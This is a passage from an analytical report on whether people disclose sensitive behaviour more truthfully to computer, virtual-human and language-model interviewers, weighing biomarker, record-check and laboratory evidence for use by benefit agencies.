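Laboratory tests of sexual behaviour provide much less support for machine interviewing. One common test detects prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in semen that stays detectable in the vagina for up to about two days. A positive result is strong evidence that a woman had recent contact with semen. A negative result doesn't rule out sex, because she may have used a condom or the protein may have broken down. The test can therefore detect false denials but not false admissions, so it measures the sensitivity of survey answers but provides little information about their specificity.

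Minnis, Steiner and colleagues (2009), in *Biomarker validation of reports of recent sexual activity*, randomly assigned 910 women in Zimbabwe to ACASI or a face-to-face interview, then tested them for signs of recent unprotected sex. Of the 196 who tested positive, 12.5% of the ACASI group and 10.9% of the interviewer group said they had not had sex in the previous two days. Another 33.7% of the ACASI group and 39.1% of the interviewer group said they had used condoms every time. The remaining 54% or so of the ACASI group and 50% of the interviewer group reported the unprotected sex that the test indicated, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

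In a South African experiment, ACASI increased disclosure on one question but did not clearly improve accuracy on another. *Assessing the reporting of adherence and sexual activity* (2011) describes 849 women who used a placebo in a rehearsal for a trial of an HIV-prevention gel and answered questions either by ACASI or face to face. The odds of reporting more than one partner were 6.4 times as high with ACASI, according to Phoo, Lobo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, but the researchers had no way to check those answers. Among women whose tests had detected semen, the odds of denying recent sex were only slightly lower with ACASI (odds ratio 0.8), a difference that could be due to chance.

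*Using biomarkers to assess the validity of sexual behavior reporting* (Kelly, Hewett and colleagues, 2014) found that young women in Kampala, Uganda, reported more of some behaviours by ACASI than face to face, but that no interview method gave answers that consistently matched the laboratory results. Phoo and colleagues note that women using ACASI in this study were more likely to deny recent unprotected sex that a test had detected. Their review covers 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, only three of which compared both methods with laboratory tests. Of the five comparisons in those three studies, three showed no significant difference between the methods, one favoured face-to-face interviews, and one, the uncertain South African result, favoured ACASI.

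These results don't rule out a benefit for more shameful subjects. Phoo and colleagues found that people reported forced sex more often by ACASI in all eight comparisons, but no swab can confirm whether a woman consented. The tests are most informative about questions where privacy probably matters least, such as whether a woman has had sex in the past two days. A woman with a husband or steady partner may find that fairly easy to admit to anyone, so a machine would do little to reduce embarrassment.

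Infections offer another check, because women who report sex should be more likely to have sexually transmitted infections than women who deny it. If a machine makes answers more accurate, this link should be stronger. In *Sexual behavior and STI/HIV status among adolescents in rural Malawi* (2008), Mensch, Hewett and colleagues randomly assigned unmarried women aged 15 to 21 to ACASI or a face-to-face interview and tested them for HIV, gonorrhoea, chlamydia and trichomoniasis. The link between infection and reported sex was instead stronger in the face-to-face interviews. Women were more likely to tell the interviewer that they had ever had sex or had had sex with a boyfriend, but more likely to tell the computer about other kinds of partner and multiple partners.

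Careless entry would explain the weaker link, since accidental answers would record some sexually active women as inexperienced and some inexperienced women as sexually active. But infection is a crude measure of sexual experience, because most sexually active women have none of these infections at a given moment and some young women have had HIV since birth. With either method, some women who denied ever having had sex tested positive, and at least some of those denials were probably false.

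The way researchers count mismatches can also make people look less honest than they are. In *A Comparison of Self-reported Condomless Sex and Yc-DNA Biomarker Data*, Boering, Seeley and colleagues (2023) used ACASI to question young women in Kampala who had recently exchanged sex for money or something else. They also tested vaginal swabs for male DNA, which can remain for about two weeks after unprotected sex. Of the 412 women with both kinds of data, 206 gave answers that didn't match the test, and the researchers concluded that the women significantly underreported unprotected sex.

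However, 193 of those 206 women had admitted unprotected sex in the past month and tested negative. Both results could be accurate if the sex took place three weeks earlier. Only 13 women said they had always used condoms but tested positive. They make up 34% of the women who claimed consistent condom use, but just 7% of the 194 women who tested positive. The other 93% had told the computer about unprotected sex. Without a comparison group, there is no way to know whether they would have told a person too.

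### Urine and hair tests for drugs

Drug tests show that honesty about substance use varies widely with the drug and the people. *Comparison of Self-Reported Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing* covers 734 urine samples from 382 African men who have sex with men. Among participants whose samples showed recent drinking, 76.7% reported using alcohol. When a sample showed recent use of another drug, the participant reported drug use only 9.0% of the time, even though the question covered at least the previous six months.

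*Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use*, by contrast, found that 89.3% of young female sex workers in Cambodia who tested positive for these drugs had reported using them in the past two days. Differences this large are much greater than the few percentage points between ACASI and an interviewer in Zimbabwe. The tests and the wording of the questions may explain some of the contrast, but the reason for asking and people's trust in whoever asks may still matter more than whether a machine asks.

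*Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* reviews similar work in the United States. In Chicago, hair tests indicated considerably more recent cocaine and heroin use than the same people reported. But in a study within the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which uses ACASI, urine tests agreed with what most people aged 12 to 25 reported about their recent drug use. That result is encouraging for ACASI, but it covers marijuana as well as cocaine, and the study did not compare ACASI with human interviewers.

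The tests are sometimes wrong. In Cambodia, six of the 31 women who reported recent stimulant use tested negative. The researchers suggest that the pills may have been too weak for the test to detect, since a quarter of samples in one analysis were less than 10% pure. Hair tests often miss cannabis. In *Substance use assessment*, published in 2026, 53.3% of participants reported using cannabis but only 42.7% had a positive hair test. A researcher who assumed the hair test was correct would count many of these participants' honest reports as false. A machine interviewer that led more cannabis users to answer honestly would then appear to make the answers less accurate.

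### Misread questions and inconsistent answers

Misunderstanding can make survey answers as inaccurate as dishonesty can. Hewett, Haberland and colleagues (2012), in *The (Mis)Reporting of Male Circumcision Status among Men and Women*, studied 1,264 men, their female partners and 840 teenage boys in Zambia and Swaziland. They asked the men and boys, either by ACASI or face to face, whether they were circumcised, and afterwards asked permission for a clinician to check. Unlike a semen test, an examination can expose errors in both directions, false claims as well as false denials.

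Between 2% and 7% of uncircumcised men, depending on the place, said they were circumcised, while the opposite mistake was less common. Among women, 11–15% were wrong about whether their partner was circumcised. Using a computer did not improve accuracy, but a picture cut errors from 13% to 10% among people who couldn't read. The researchers concluded that most of the errors came from not understanding what circumcision is. They cite a South African survey in which 45% of men who said they were circumcised were not, partly because some had been through a traditional initiation that doesn't always remove the foreskin. A man who believes a wrong answer will give it to either a person or a machine.

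The computer did help people admit that they didn't know. In urban Swaziland, 9% of women using ACASI said they didn't know whether their partner was circumcised, compared with 3% of those who spoke to an interviewer. In rural Zambia, the figures were 6% and 2%. Some women probably guessed when speaking to an interviewer to avoid looking ignorant. A count of sensitive admissions would not include this gain in accuracy. A benefit claimant who can't remember when she left her last job might similarly be more willing to admit it to a machine, provided it offers "don't know" as an answer.

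Consistent answers can still be wrong, although researchers sometimes use consistency as a substitute for an outside check. Someone who denies everything, for example, can easily give the same answers each time. *Consistency in the reporting of sexual behaviour by adolescent girls in Kenya* (Hewett, Mensch and Erulkar, 2004) found that girls questioned by an interviewer gave much more consistent answers than girls using ACASI, both within the main interview and between it and a later one. The researchers were suspicious of this consistency because the girls questioned by an interviewer also reported far less coerced sex and fewer kinds of partner.

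Some inconsistent answers given to a machine are simply mistakes, however. A person can tell a basic program that she has never had sex and then enter three partners. A human interviewer would probably query this. Phoo and colleagues note that a programmer can add a check that asks her to re-enter her answer. The check makes the record consistent but doesn't determine which answer was true. She may change the true one, especially if saying she has never had sex lets her skip more questions.

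In *Exploring Discordance Between Biologic and Self-Reported Measures of Semen Exposure*, Carter, Bailey and colleagues (2013) interviewed 11 women at a clinic in Kingston, Jamaica, to try to find out why survey answers and test results disagree. The women had said in a survey that they had abstained or used condoms, but then tested positive for semen. An interviewer went over the past few days with them again before mentioning the test result.

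Six of the 11 gave a possible or probable explanation. One said a condom had come off, and others thought a condom might have burst. Another laughed and admitted that she hadn't used one the last time, and said she had been embarrassed because the doctor wouldn't have approved. Only one of the six gave her explanation before the interviewer mentioned the test, so asking again without that evidence was much less effective. The sample is tiny, and the conversations upset some women, one of whom began to question the researchers' motives. But the result gives reason to doubt that a chatbot could correct a false record through follow-up questions alone.

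### Known benefit fraud

The record check closest to a high-stakes interview took place in the Netherlands in 1995. For *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues surveyed people in three cities whom the authorities had already caught committing benefit fraud. All had received a penalty or a cut in income. The interviewers didn't know this, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out. The researchers asked them whether they had ever failed to declare part of their income to the social security department, although the law required them to declare it.

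Everyone in the analysis had committed fraud, so the percentage who admitted it directly measures each method's sensitivity. Only 25% admitted it to a human interviewer, and 19% admitted it on a computer whose screen the interviewer couldn't see. Only 47 people answered by computer, so the result is consistent with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer admissions than face to face to about 8 points more. Even an 8-point increase would leave two-thirds of the fraud undisclosed.

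Most of the respondents had little schooling, and many also had trouble using the computer. The researchers had to switch 22% of those assigned to it to a human interviewer because they couldn't manage the program or couldn't read well enough, and 30% needed help. Some of the denials may have been sincere, since officials counted reporting a new job late as fraud, and people who had done that might not have thought they were hiding income.

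Two versions of a technique called randomised response did better. In one, the respondent secretly rolled two dice and had to say yes if they added up to 2, 3 or 4, say no if they added up to 11 or 12, and otherwise answer truthfully. No one could tell whether a particular yes was an admission or had been required by the dice. On average, though, a sixth of people would have to say yes and three-quarters would answer the question, so the researchers could subtract the forced answers and estimate the share who had admitted fraud. The estimate was 43%. The other version, which used coloured cards, gave 49%.

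These gains may partly reflect random answering. If everyone ignored the instructions and answered at random, the same calculations would give 44% for the dice and 50% for the cards, almost exactly what van der Heijden and colleagues found. People can follow the card method, since it gave sensible results on easy questions in a separate survey of the general population, where 68% owned a car by this method and 67% when asked directly. But the fraud sample was less educated, and about a fifth of those using the cards found them difficult to understand. In any case, randomised response can't be used to decide a claim, because it works by preventing anyone from learning an individual's answer.

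The researchers had promised that the social security department would not see the answers, and the cases were already closed. Someone whose fraud is undiscovered has much more to lose when speaking to the agency's own chatbot. Respondents on unemployment benefit were less willing to admit fraud than those who had left the benefit system, which the researchers interpret as fear of repercussions.

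People aren't always less honest when their answers have consequences. *Validity of self-reported substance use* compared primary health care patients with participants in a research study in Iran. Among people with a positive opioid test, 50% of the patients and 39% of the study participants reported recent use, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients may expect a truthful answer to get them better care.

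The Dutch results give little reason to think that a computer would get benefit claimants to admit undeclared cash work. When claimants describe symptoms that could raise their payments, false admissions matter as well as false denials. Suppose the 1,000 people who answered machine B were disability claimants asked about a severe symptom instead of cocaine use. An agency that believed every yes would correctly accept 50 claimants and wrongly accept 36, and it would miss another 50 who had the symptom but denied it.

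## Laboratory interviews with virtual humans

In most survey experiments, the computer moves on to the next question whatever the person reveals. A virtual human has a face and reacts to the answer, which restores some of the social interaction that ACASI removes. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) built the best-known virtual interviewer. They used it to separate the effect of a human actually running the interview from the effect of the person believing that one is, which ordinary comparisons mix together. The belief seems to matter more, at least for how anxious people feel. Other laboratories have found that people may disclose less when a machine has a face or converses well.

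### How the USC interviewer works

The virtual human in USC's SimSensei system is a woman called Ellie. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version run by two hidden operators. One chose what Ellie said from 191 lines, 87 of them interview questions, and the other chose from 23 nods, smiles and other gestures. A single operator had found it too difficult to do both.

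The automatic version of Ellie has about 100 lines, including 60 main questions that it asks in a mostly fixed order over 15 to 25 minutes. It detects very little of the meaning of people's replies. One program transcribes the reply, and another averages the scores of its words, using a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. If the average is negative enough, Ellie may express sympathy, and if the reply is very short, it may ask for more.

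In one interview, Ellie asked how the participant had been feeling lately, and the participant replied, "Not good at all." The answer took less than four seconds, so Ellie asked to hear more. The participant then talked about leaving prison, getting older and regretting past decisions. The software classified this second reply as negative, and Ellie said, "I'm sorry."

To avoid misplaced sympathy, the developers programmed the software to treat replies of one or two words, and replies containing a negation, as neutral. The hidden operators could make Ellie exclaim "wow!", but the developers left this out of the automatic version because knowing when to be surprised requires real understanding.

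During the conversation, the system can use a camera and microphone to track the person's smiles, gaze, head position and voice. The developers want clinicians to use these measurements as signs of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. The system's purpose is to help assess people, even though they may feel that Ellie isn't judging them.

In a study by DeVault and colleagues, people who had been told that Ellie was automatic rated their interviews. Of those the software actually interviewed, 88% agreed that they had been willing to share information, compared with 84% of those who unknowingly spoke to Ellie's operators. People rated the operators' version as a better listener and felt more rapport with it. Rapport with the software was about the same as in earlier face-to-face interviews, but different people took part in those, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them.

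### Believing that a human is watching

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults for an experiment through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran Ellie, and told the others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what Ellie said. In each group, software ran Ellie for some participants and two hidden operators ran her for the rest, so what participants had been told was sometimes false.

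After the interview, participants rated statements about whether they had been afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. They also completed a questionnaire measuring impression management, or how hard people try to look good to others. Higher scores in the first two rows of the table mean more fear and more impression management.

| Average score | Told software ran Ellie | Told a human ran Ellie | Operators really ran Ellie | Software really ran Ellie |
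|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Ease of using the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

People who thought they were talking to software scored lower on fear and image management. Whether software or a human operator actually ran the interview made no significant difference to either score, although people found the human-operated version easier to use.

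Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Gratch and colleagues report a *d* of 0.75 for fear, but the averages and test statistic they give imply about 0.39. At 0.39, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who expected a human would be more fearful about 61% of the time. They report a *d* of 0.37 for impression management, a difference that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

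It makes sense that belief mattered more than actual control. Participants couldn't see the operators, so an operator could affect them only through what Ellie did on screen, and the operators and the software used much the same lines and gestures. The software made more mistakes, but a badly timed nod is merely annoying. Being told that a stranger is watching, whether or not it's true, suggests that someone disapproves.

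The researchers' exclusions make the result less certain. They dropped 21 sessions because the operators had learned what the participant believed. They also dropped everyone who, when asked afterwards, gave the wrong answer about who was supposed to be controlling Ellie. Judging from the totals, that was about 64 people, or nearly three in ten of those remaining. After further losses to technical failures and missing answers, the analysis of impression management included 145 people and the analysis of fear included 134.

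Excluding people because of what they believed can bias the comparison. Suppose nervous people are more likely to suspect a hidden watcher, whatever the researchers tell them. They would fail the check and be excluded if they were in the software group, but would pass it in the human group. The human group would then look more fearful even if the instructions had no effect. Comparing everyone by what the researchers had told them would have avoided this bias. It would also be more useful to an agency, which controls what it tells people but not what they believe.

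These scores measure how people felt and presented themselves, not what they disclosed. A companion paper led by Gale Lucas, also from 2014, added two measures of behaviour. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an observer rated people's willingness to disclose from their answers to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. The researchers also analysed video of participants' faces. People who thought they were talking only to a computer were more willing to disclose and showed more intense sadness.

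The questions were personal. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, mentions questions about something participants felt guilty about and an event they wished to erase from memory. The companion paper also involved 239 adults recruited through Craigslist. They were apparently the same people, so the paper adds new measures but is not an independent replication. Neither paper tested whether the more open answers were more accurate.

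*Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* also gives reason to be cautious about the sadness result. It compared an avatar with a human interviewer and found no difference in people's emotions, facial expressions or gaze, whether or not they had depression. The USC team instead compared two beliefs about the same figure, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But the avatar study suggests that replacing a human interviewer with an animated one isn't enough to make people show more emotion.

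The instructions also changed two things at once, because in the human version a person both controlled Ellie and watched the participant. The watching was probably what bothered people. One participant complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." But the experiment had no group who believed that software was asking the questions while a human watched, or that a human would read the answers later. Agencies are most likely to use those arrangements.

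Two other studies suggest that belief about who is in control isn't the whole explanation. Kang and Gratch (2014) describe an earlier experiment in which people talked about themselves more to animated figures than to real humans over a computer link. The figures were presented as avatars, which usually means that a person controls them. If participants believed this, hiding the other person's real face must have helped by itself. In *Look into my eyes*, eyewitnesses who thought a computer ran an avatar interviewer reported about as much correct information as those who thought a human did. Only 14 people thought it was a computer, and the researchers hadn't assigned these beliefs at random. Still, this result would be expected if belief matters mainly when people have something embarrassing to hide.

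Fear of judgement should also affect some people more than others. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure* (2010) concludes that virtual humans can be better than human interviewers at getting socially anxious people to talk about themselves. An average over all participants could hide a large benefit for this group.

### Soldiers' symptoms

The USC team then tried a virtual human with people who had a practical reason not to disclose symptoms. The 24 National Guard members in the study by Lucas and colleagues had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. They completed the official post-deployment form and an anonymous version of it, and also spoke to a virtual human. Each method included three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

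Each person could report up to three symptoms, for a group maximum of 72. The group reported about 6 on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual human. The difference between the virtual human and each form was statistically significant, but the interviews differed from the forms in much more than who or what asked the questions.

| Feature | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual human |
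|---|---|---|---|
| Answers enter the military health record | Yes | No | No |
| Type of answer | Yes or no | Yes or no | Spoken, in the person's own words |
| Wording of the questions | Official | Official | Looser |
| Order | Before or after the other two | Before the virtual human | After the anonymous form |
| Average symptoms reported, out of three | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

The wording alone could explain much of the difference in what people reported. The official form asks whether, in the past month, they have had nightmares or unwanted thoughts about an experience that was "frightening, horrible, or upsetting". The virtual human asked people to describe any bad dreams about their experiences, or times when thoughts or memories kept going through their heads. The second question is easier to say something about, and many people who have never had PTSD could do so.

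Two coders then classified each spoken answer as a yes or a no. They always agreed, which shows that they used the same standard but not that it matched the form's. For example, they counted one person as avoiding reminders of past events because that person reported trying to leave situations early and stay away from certain people. Someone could say that to a virtual human and still truthfully answer no on the form.

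In a second study, Lucas and colleagues used the same wording for the anonymous form and the virtual human. The 126 serving and former military personnel in the analysis reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the form, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The difference had been almost three times as large in the first study, so that study's looser wording may have produced much of it.

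The increase came almost entirely from people who scored in the lower half on a separate PTSD questionnaire. They reported an average of 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the virtual human, while those in the upper half reported about 1.9 in both cases. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual human could detect people whom ordinary screening misses. They may be right, but some of this pattern would appear even if nobody became more candid. The lower half would include people who tended to answer "no" on questionnaires that day, perhaps because they were hurrying or read the questions strictly. They would score low on a second form for the same reason, so an open conversation would seem to uncover hidden symptoms.

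In both studies, participants also completed the anonymous form before talking to the virtual human, so they had already thought about their symptoms when the conversation began. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that this order and the open-ended questions could have contributed to the extra disclosure, but they credit rapport because both methods were anonymous. A proper test would compare Ellie with an otherwise identical interviewer that didn't nod or sympathise.

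In the second study, people still serving reported far fewer symptoms than veterans, an average of 0.16 compared with 1.27, and there was no sign that the virtual human narrowed this gap. Those still serving may have been healthier, or they may have worried about their careers despite the promise of confidentiality. The virtual human's interviews did not become part of anyone's military record in either study. The results therefore do not show whether soldiers would tell it more than they write on the official form if their commanders or doctors could see both.

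### Faces and conversation

The USC experiments on belief all used the same animated woman, so they couldn't show whether a face helps or hinders disclosure. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind et al., 2013) tested this with 235 people. Participants answered questions from a human interviewer face to face, from ACASI with no face, or from one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement. All four used the same woman's or man's voice, and the researchers copied the animated movements from that interviewer.

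Lind and colleagues focused on ten questions that people had answered differently with ACASI than with the human interviewer, usually disclosing more to ACASI. On most of these questions, people also disclosed more to ACASI than to either animated interviewer, even though no human asked the questions in any of those versions. This suggests that much of ACASI's advantage comes from not showing a face. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because questions chosen for high disclosure to ACASI will include some where disclosure was high by chance.

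Pickard and Roster (2020) found much the same when they compared how 158 people disclosed to ACASI without a face, a virtual human and a real human. They measured disclosure using participants' own reports and trained judges' ratings. People disclosed more to ACASI than to the other two combined, and about equally to the virtual human and the real one. However, Lucas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Pickard and others in which people felt more comfortable disclosing to a virtual human than to a real one, so greater comfort may not lead people to disclose more.

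Good conversation might also discourage disclosure. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance on socially desirable responding*, randomly assigned US students to a human interviewer, an online survey or a text chatbot. The chatbots varied in whether they had an animated face and, separately, in whether they responded to what the student said during the opening small talk or gave generic replies. If a student mentioned hiking, for example, the more responsive chatbot asked when the student had started, while the generic one asked what else the student enjoyed. All the chatbots then asked the same questions about drinking and health, and their replies no longer differed. The analysis covered 165 students.

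| Average answer | Human interviewer | Online survey | Chatbot with generic replies | Chatbot with relevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Days with exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Students reported less drinking to the human interviewer than to the chatbots. They also reported less drinking to the chatbot with relevant replies than to the one with generic replies. In the raw figures, the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant for days drunk but not for drinks per week. The method made no clear difference to the answers about diet and exercise.

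Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that a more capable chatbot gets less accurate answers because students try to make a better impression on it. Their figures could also mean that the more capable chatbot got more accurate answers. Students reported 2.6 drunken days to the chatbot with relevant replies and 2.5 in the survey, but many more to the generic chatbot. Perhaps they didn't take a chatbot seriously when it ignored what they said, and typed careless or boastful numbers. The researchers had no record of how much anyone drank, and they acknowledge that some students may have exaggerated.

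The animated face had no significant effect in this experiment. It played in a loop without reacting to the student, so it may not have felt like another person being present. The students also rated drinking as only slightly more sensitive than diet and exercise. Both would make an effect harder to detect than in the studies by Lind and colleagues and by Pickard and Roster. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes another experiment in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual interface cue.

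Conversational skill clearly helps when people have trouble understanding a question. In *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, people gave more accurate answers to virtual interviewers that could explain what a question meant, and asked them for clarification more often. A claimant who doesn't know whether a week of sick pay counts as employment needs that help, even if the interviewer's conversational skill makes her more guarded about her drinking. Language-model agents can give relevant replies on almost any subject, so this trade-off matters more for them than for scripted chatbots.

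Some effects of disclosure may not depend on the listener. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) studied 98 people using an online chat platform and found that those who disclosed to a chatbot benefited as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a human. The benefits came mainly from talking about feelings rather than facts. This is consistent with the USC results, because feeling better after a conversation is different from being willing to begin it. The study suggests that telling a machine about a painful experience isn't necessarily worse than telling a person.

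### Which explanation fits best

Fear of being judged in the moment is the explanation that best fits the USC belief experiment. Ellie's face, questions and sympathetic remarks were the same for everyone, so they can't explain why people were less afraid when they thought nobody was watching. Fear of judgment also fits the finding that socially anxious people benefited more.

The idea that people disclose less when they think a human is evaluating them can't easily explain why a face reduced disclosure in the two experiments with ACASI, because the animated interviewer gave people no more reason to think so. The social-presence account predicts that result. Both explanations could be right if a face makes people feel judged even when they know it belongs to a machine. Nass and Moon's idea that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers would explain that reaction, and also why students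 might be more guarded with a chatbot that seemed to listen.

The evidence for rapport is weaker. Lucas and colleagues cite experiments in which virtual humans built more rapport when they nodded and murmured at appropriate moments than when they did so at random, and evidence that such behaviour can prompt people to disclose more. If a machine has a face, it is probably better for it to respond appropriately. But a responsive face may still get less disclosure than no face, and the hidden operators built more rapport than the software without making people any less afraid. Any advantage may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which social desirability affected people's answers to a virtual human more over time, but affected their answers to a text-based system less.

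These experiments can't show how much a sense of anonymity matters. The USC team's promise of anonymity may have been less convincing to people who thought a stranger was watching. In these studies, only the soldiers' official form put a person's answers in an official record, and it also differed from the virtual human in wording and format.

### When officials will read the transcript

The USC researchers tried to convince people in the software condition that nobody was observing their answers. An agency can't honestly tell claimants the same thing. It can say that nobody is listening now and that an official will read the transcript later, but none of these experiments tested that statement.

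Some of the benefit would probably remain even if an official read the answers later. The soldiers knew that the research team had video of their interviews, and they still described more symptoms to the virtual human than on the anonymous form, although wording and order may explain the difference. The older envelope technique also makes people more honest, even though someone later reads their answers. An official who reads about suicidal thoughts the next day can't look shocked in front of the claimant, and the claimant doesn't have to watch for a reaction while deciding what to say.

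However, the researchers who watched the soldiers' videos had no power over the soldiers' careers, whereas a benefit official can stop a payment. If an honest notice told the claimant described at the start of this report who reads her file, she might still be more willing to mention suicidal thoughts to a machine than to a caseworker. But the notice could make her less willing to disclose her drinking, and it would give her no new reason to admit her cash work. If the agency adds that software will rate her credibility, she may also start to fear the machine's judgement, as people might with an avatar built for security screening.

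A claimant may not take in a notice that people will read her answers. In the USC experiment, about 64 people gave the wrong answer about who was controlling Ellie, even though the researchers had explained it with diagrams just before the interview. A claimant who misses the notice might tell the machine about her drinking because she thinks nobody will read it, then find her words quoted in a decision letter. She would regret the disclosure and probably be more careful at her next interview.

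To measure how much an honest notice about the audience reduces disclosure, researchers could use the same software with everyone and randomly vary only what they tell people: that no official will see the answers, that an official will read them later, or that an official is watching now. They would need to keep everyone in the analysis, including those who misunderstood the notice. They would also need to check some answers against records, because a claimant who knows that an official will read the transcript may both hide her drinking and exaggerate her symptoms.

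## Experiments with language-model interviewers

The virtual interviewer Ellie could say "I'm sorry" after a sad reply without detecting what was sad about it. A language-model interviewer bases each question on the content of the previous answer, so it can ask a bereaved person about the death she has just mentioned. This should help it find facts that a fixed questionnaire misses. It also makes the interviewer less like the silent forms and recorded voices that produced most of the evidence that people are more candid with machines. In recent experiments, people have usually given language-model interviewers more text than they type into ordinary survey boxes. It is much less certain that people reveal more embarrassing things to them or tell them the truth more often.

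### How each turn works

Suppose an agency's system telephones a disability claimant and asks how she is sleeping. She replies that she has a drink most evenings to help her fall asleep. The language model receives a transcript of her words and an interview guide, which lists the topics to cover and the rules for asking about them. It composes a spoken reply, perhaps a question about how much she drinks, and the cycle repeats until the system has covered the guide or run out of time. Errors carry forward, so if the system transcribes "I never drink alone" as "I drink alone", the model may ask how often she does it.

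Designers give the model different amounts of freedom. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) wrote the main questions themselves and used a model to check whether an earlier answer had already covered the next question, reword questions to fit what the person had said, and compose follow-ups. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) instead gave one model a single set of instructions to let people raise topics themselves, ask for concrete events instead of generalities, and try to understand people as they understand themselves. Fixed main questions make it easier for an agency to show that it asked every claimant about the same things.

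Follow-up questions also have different purposes. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes elaboration probes, used to get more detail, from relevance probes, used to return to the question after an off-topic answer. In a confirmation probe, the machine states its interpretation of an answer and asks whether it is right, as in "So you drink every day?"

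Asking people to confirm a chatbot's classification of their answers can add errors. In a web survey with 1,800 people, Barari and colleagues had chatbots classify answers during the interview and check some of the classifications with the person. The chatbots classified moderately well, but people's tendency to agree slightly increased the number of categories wrongly applied to them. A tired claimant who drinks four nights a week but says yes to "every day" has made a false admission rather than a more candid one.

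Instructions don't guarantee good interviewing. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, classified all 428 turns that a voice interviewer took with 15 US students. Only 4.9% of the turns asked the student to go deeper into an answer, while 27.1% only acknowledged it. The researchers had told the model to ask one question at a time, yet 28.7% of the turns that included a question asked several. Students often answered the first and ignored the rest. If a machine asks a claimant whether she has worked since March and how much she earned, and she answers only the first question, the missing answer could look like evasion.

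Other systems ask too many questions. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people. Repetitive questioning was the most common failure in the interviews that participants rated worst. One participant complained that the machine had asked the same question six times and the answer was still no. If a machine repeatedly asked a claimant whether she had other income, she might start looking for something to confess.

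All five systems ran on the same language model, so the instructions and software around it probably caused most of the differences between them. One system was especially likely to repeat itself. Another collected the most relevant material and moved people on from topics they had already covered. Results from one language-model interviewer may therefore not apply to another, even if both use the same model.

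### Comparisons with human interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a trained but non-expert human interviewer or an AI. Both used the same chat window and guide, and the students knew which one was interviewing them. The interviewers asked about a time when the students needed help with their studies and got it, and a time when they needed help but didn't ask. The analysis covers 41 interviews.

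| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered | 14 | 31 |
| Average characters per answer | 150 | 112 |
| Average characters per interview | 1,968 | 3,244 |
| Average time to produce a follow-up | 39 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Average specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Students who skipped a question | 0 of 21 | 5 of 20 |

The AI collected 65% more text, mainly because it typed faster. The median interview lasted about 28 or 29 minutes with either interviewer, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions in that time. Seven of its 20 interviews reached the guide's maximum of 44 questions. Students wrote shorter answers to the AI, although that difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

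Specificity scores, which measure how much concrete detail an answer contains, look similar for human and machine interviewers, but the sample is too small to show that the two are equivalent. Human interviewers could have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, which would matter to an agency that needs names and dates.

Both groups had a button for skipping questions, but only students interviewed by the AI used it, 22 times in all. Perhaps refusing a machine is less awkward than refusing a person, or the AI's many follow-ups became tedious. Five people are too few to tell. If refusing is easier, that isn't necessarily bad for accuracy, because a skipped question shows an official that something is missing, which an evasive answer may not do. It would be bad for the claimant if the official treated every skip as a refusal to cooperate.

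These results exclude all four AI interviews from the first day, when the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the conversation. The researchers discarded those interviews and revised the system. A claimant whose interview went this way would need someone to notice and offer her another.

Asking for help with an essay is at most mildly embarrassing, so the experiment can't show whether people disclose more shameful things to an AI. An earlier student experiment by Wuttke and colleagues also compared human and AI interviewers, but Barari and colleagues note that student monitors oversaw those conversations, which made it hard to tell whether a chatbot reduces social desirability bias.

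Some researchers get more out of small samples by having each person answer every interviewer. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) uses recordings from three such experiments. In the largest, 61 people answered a human, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. This design avoids the risk that one group has more talkative people than another. But someone who has just told a human about her depression may have less to say about it to a smart speaker, and randomising the order spreads this effect evenly across the interviewers without removing it.

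### More words and more reasons

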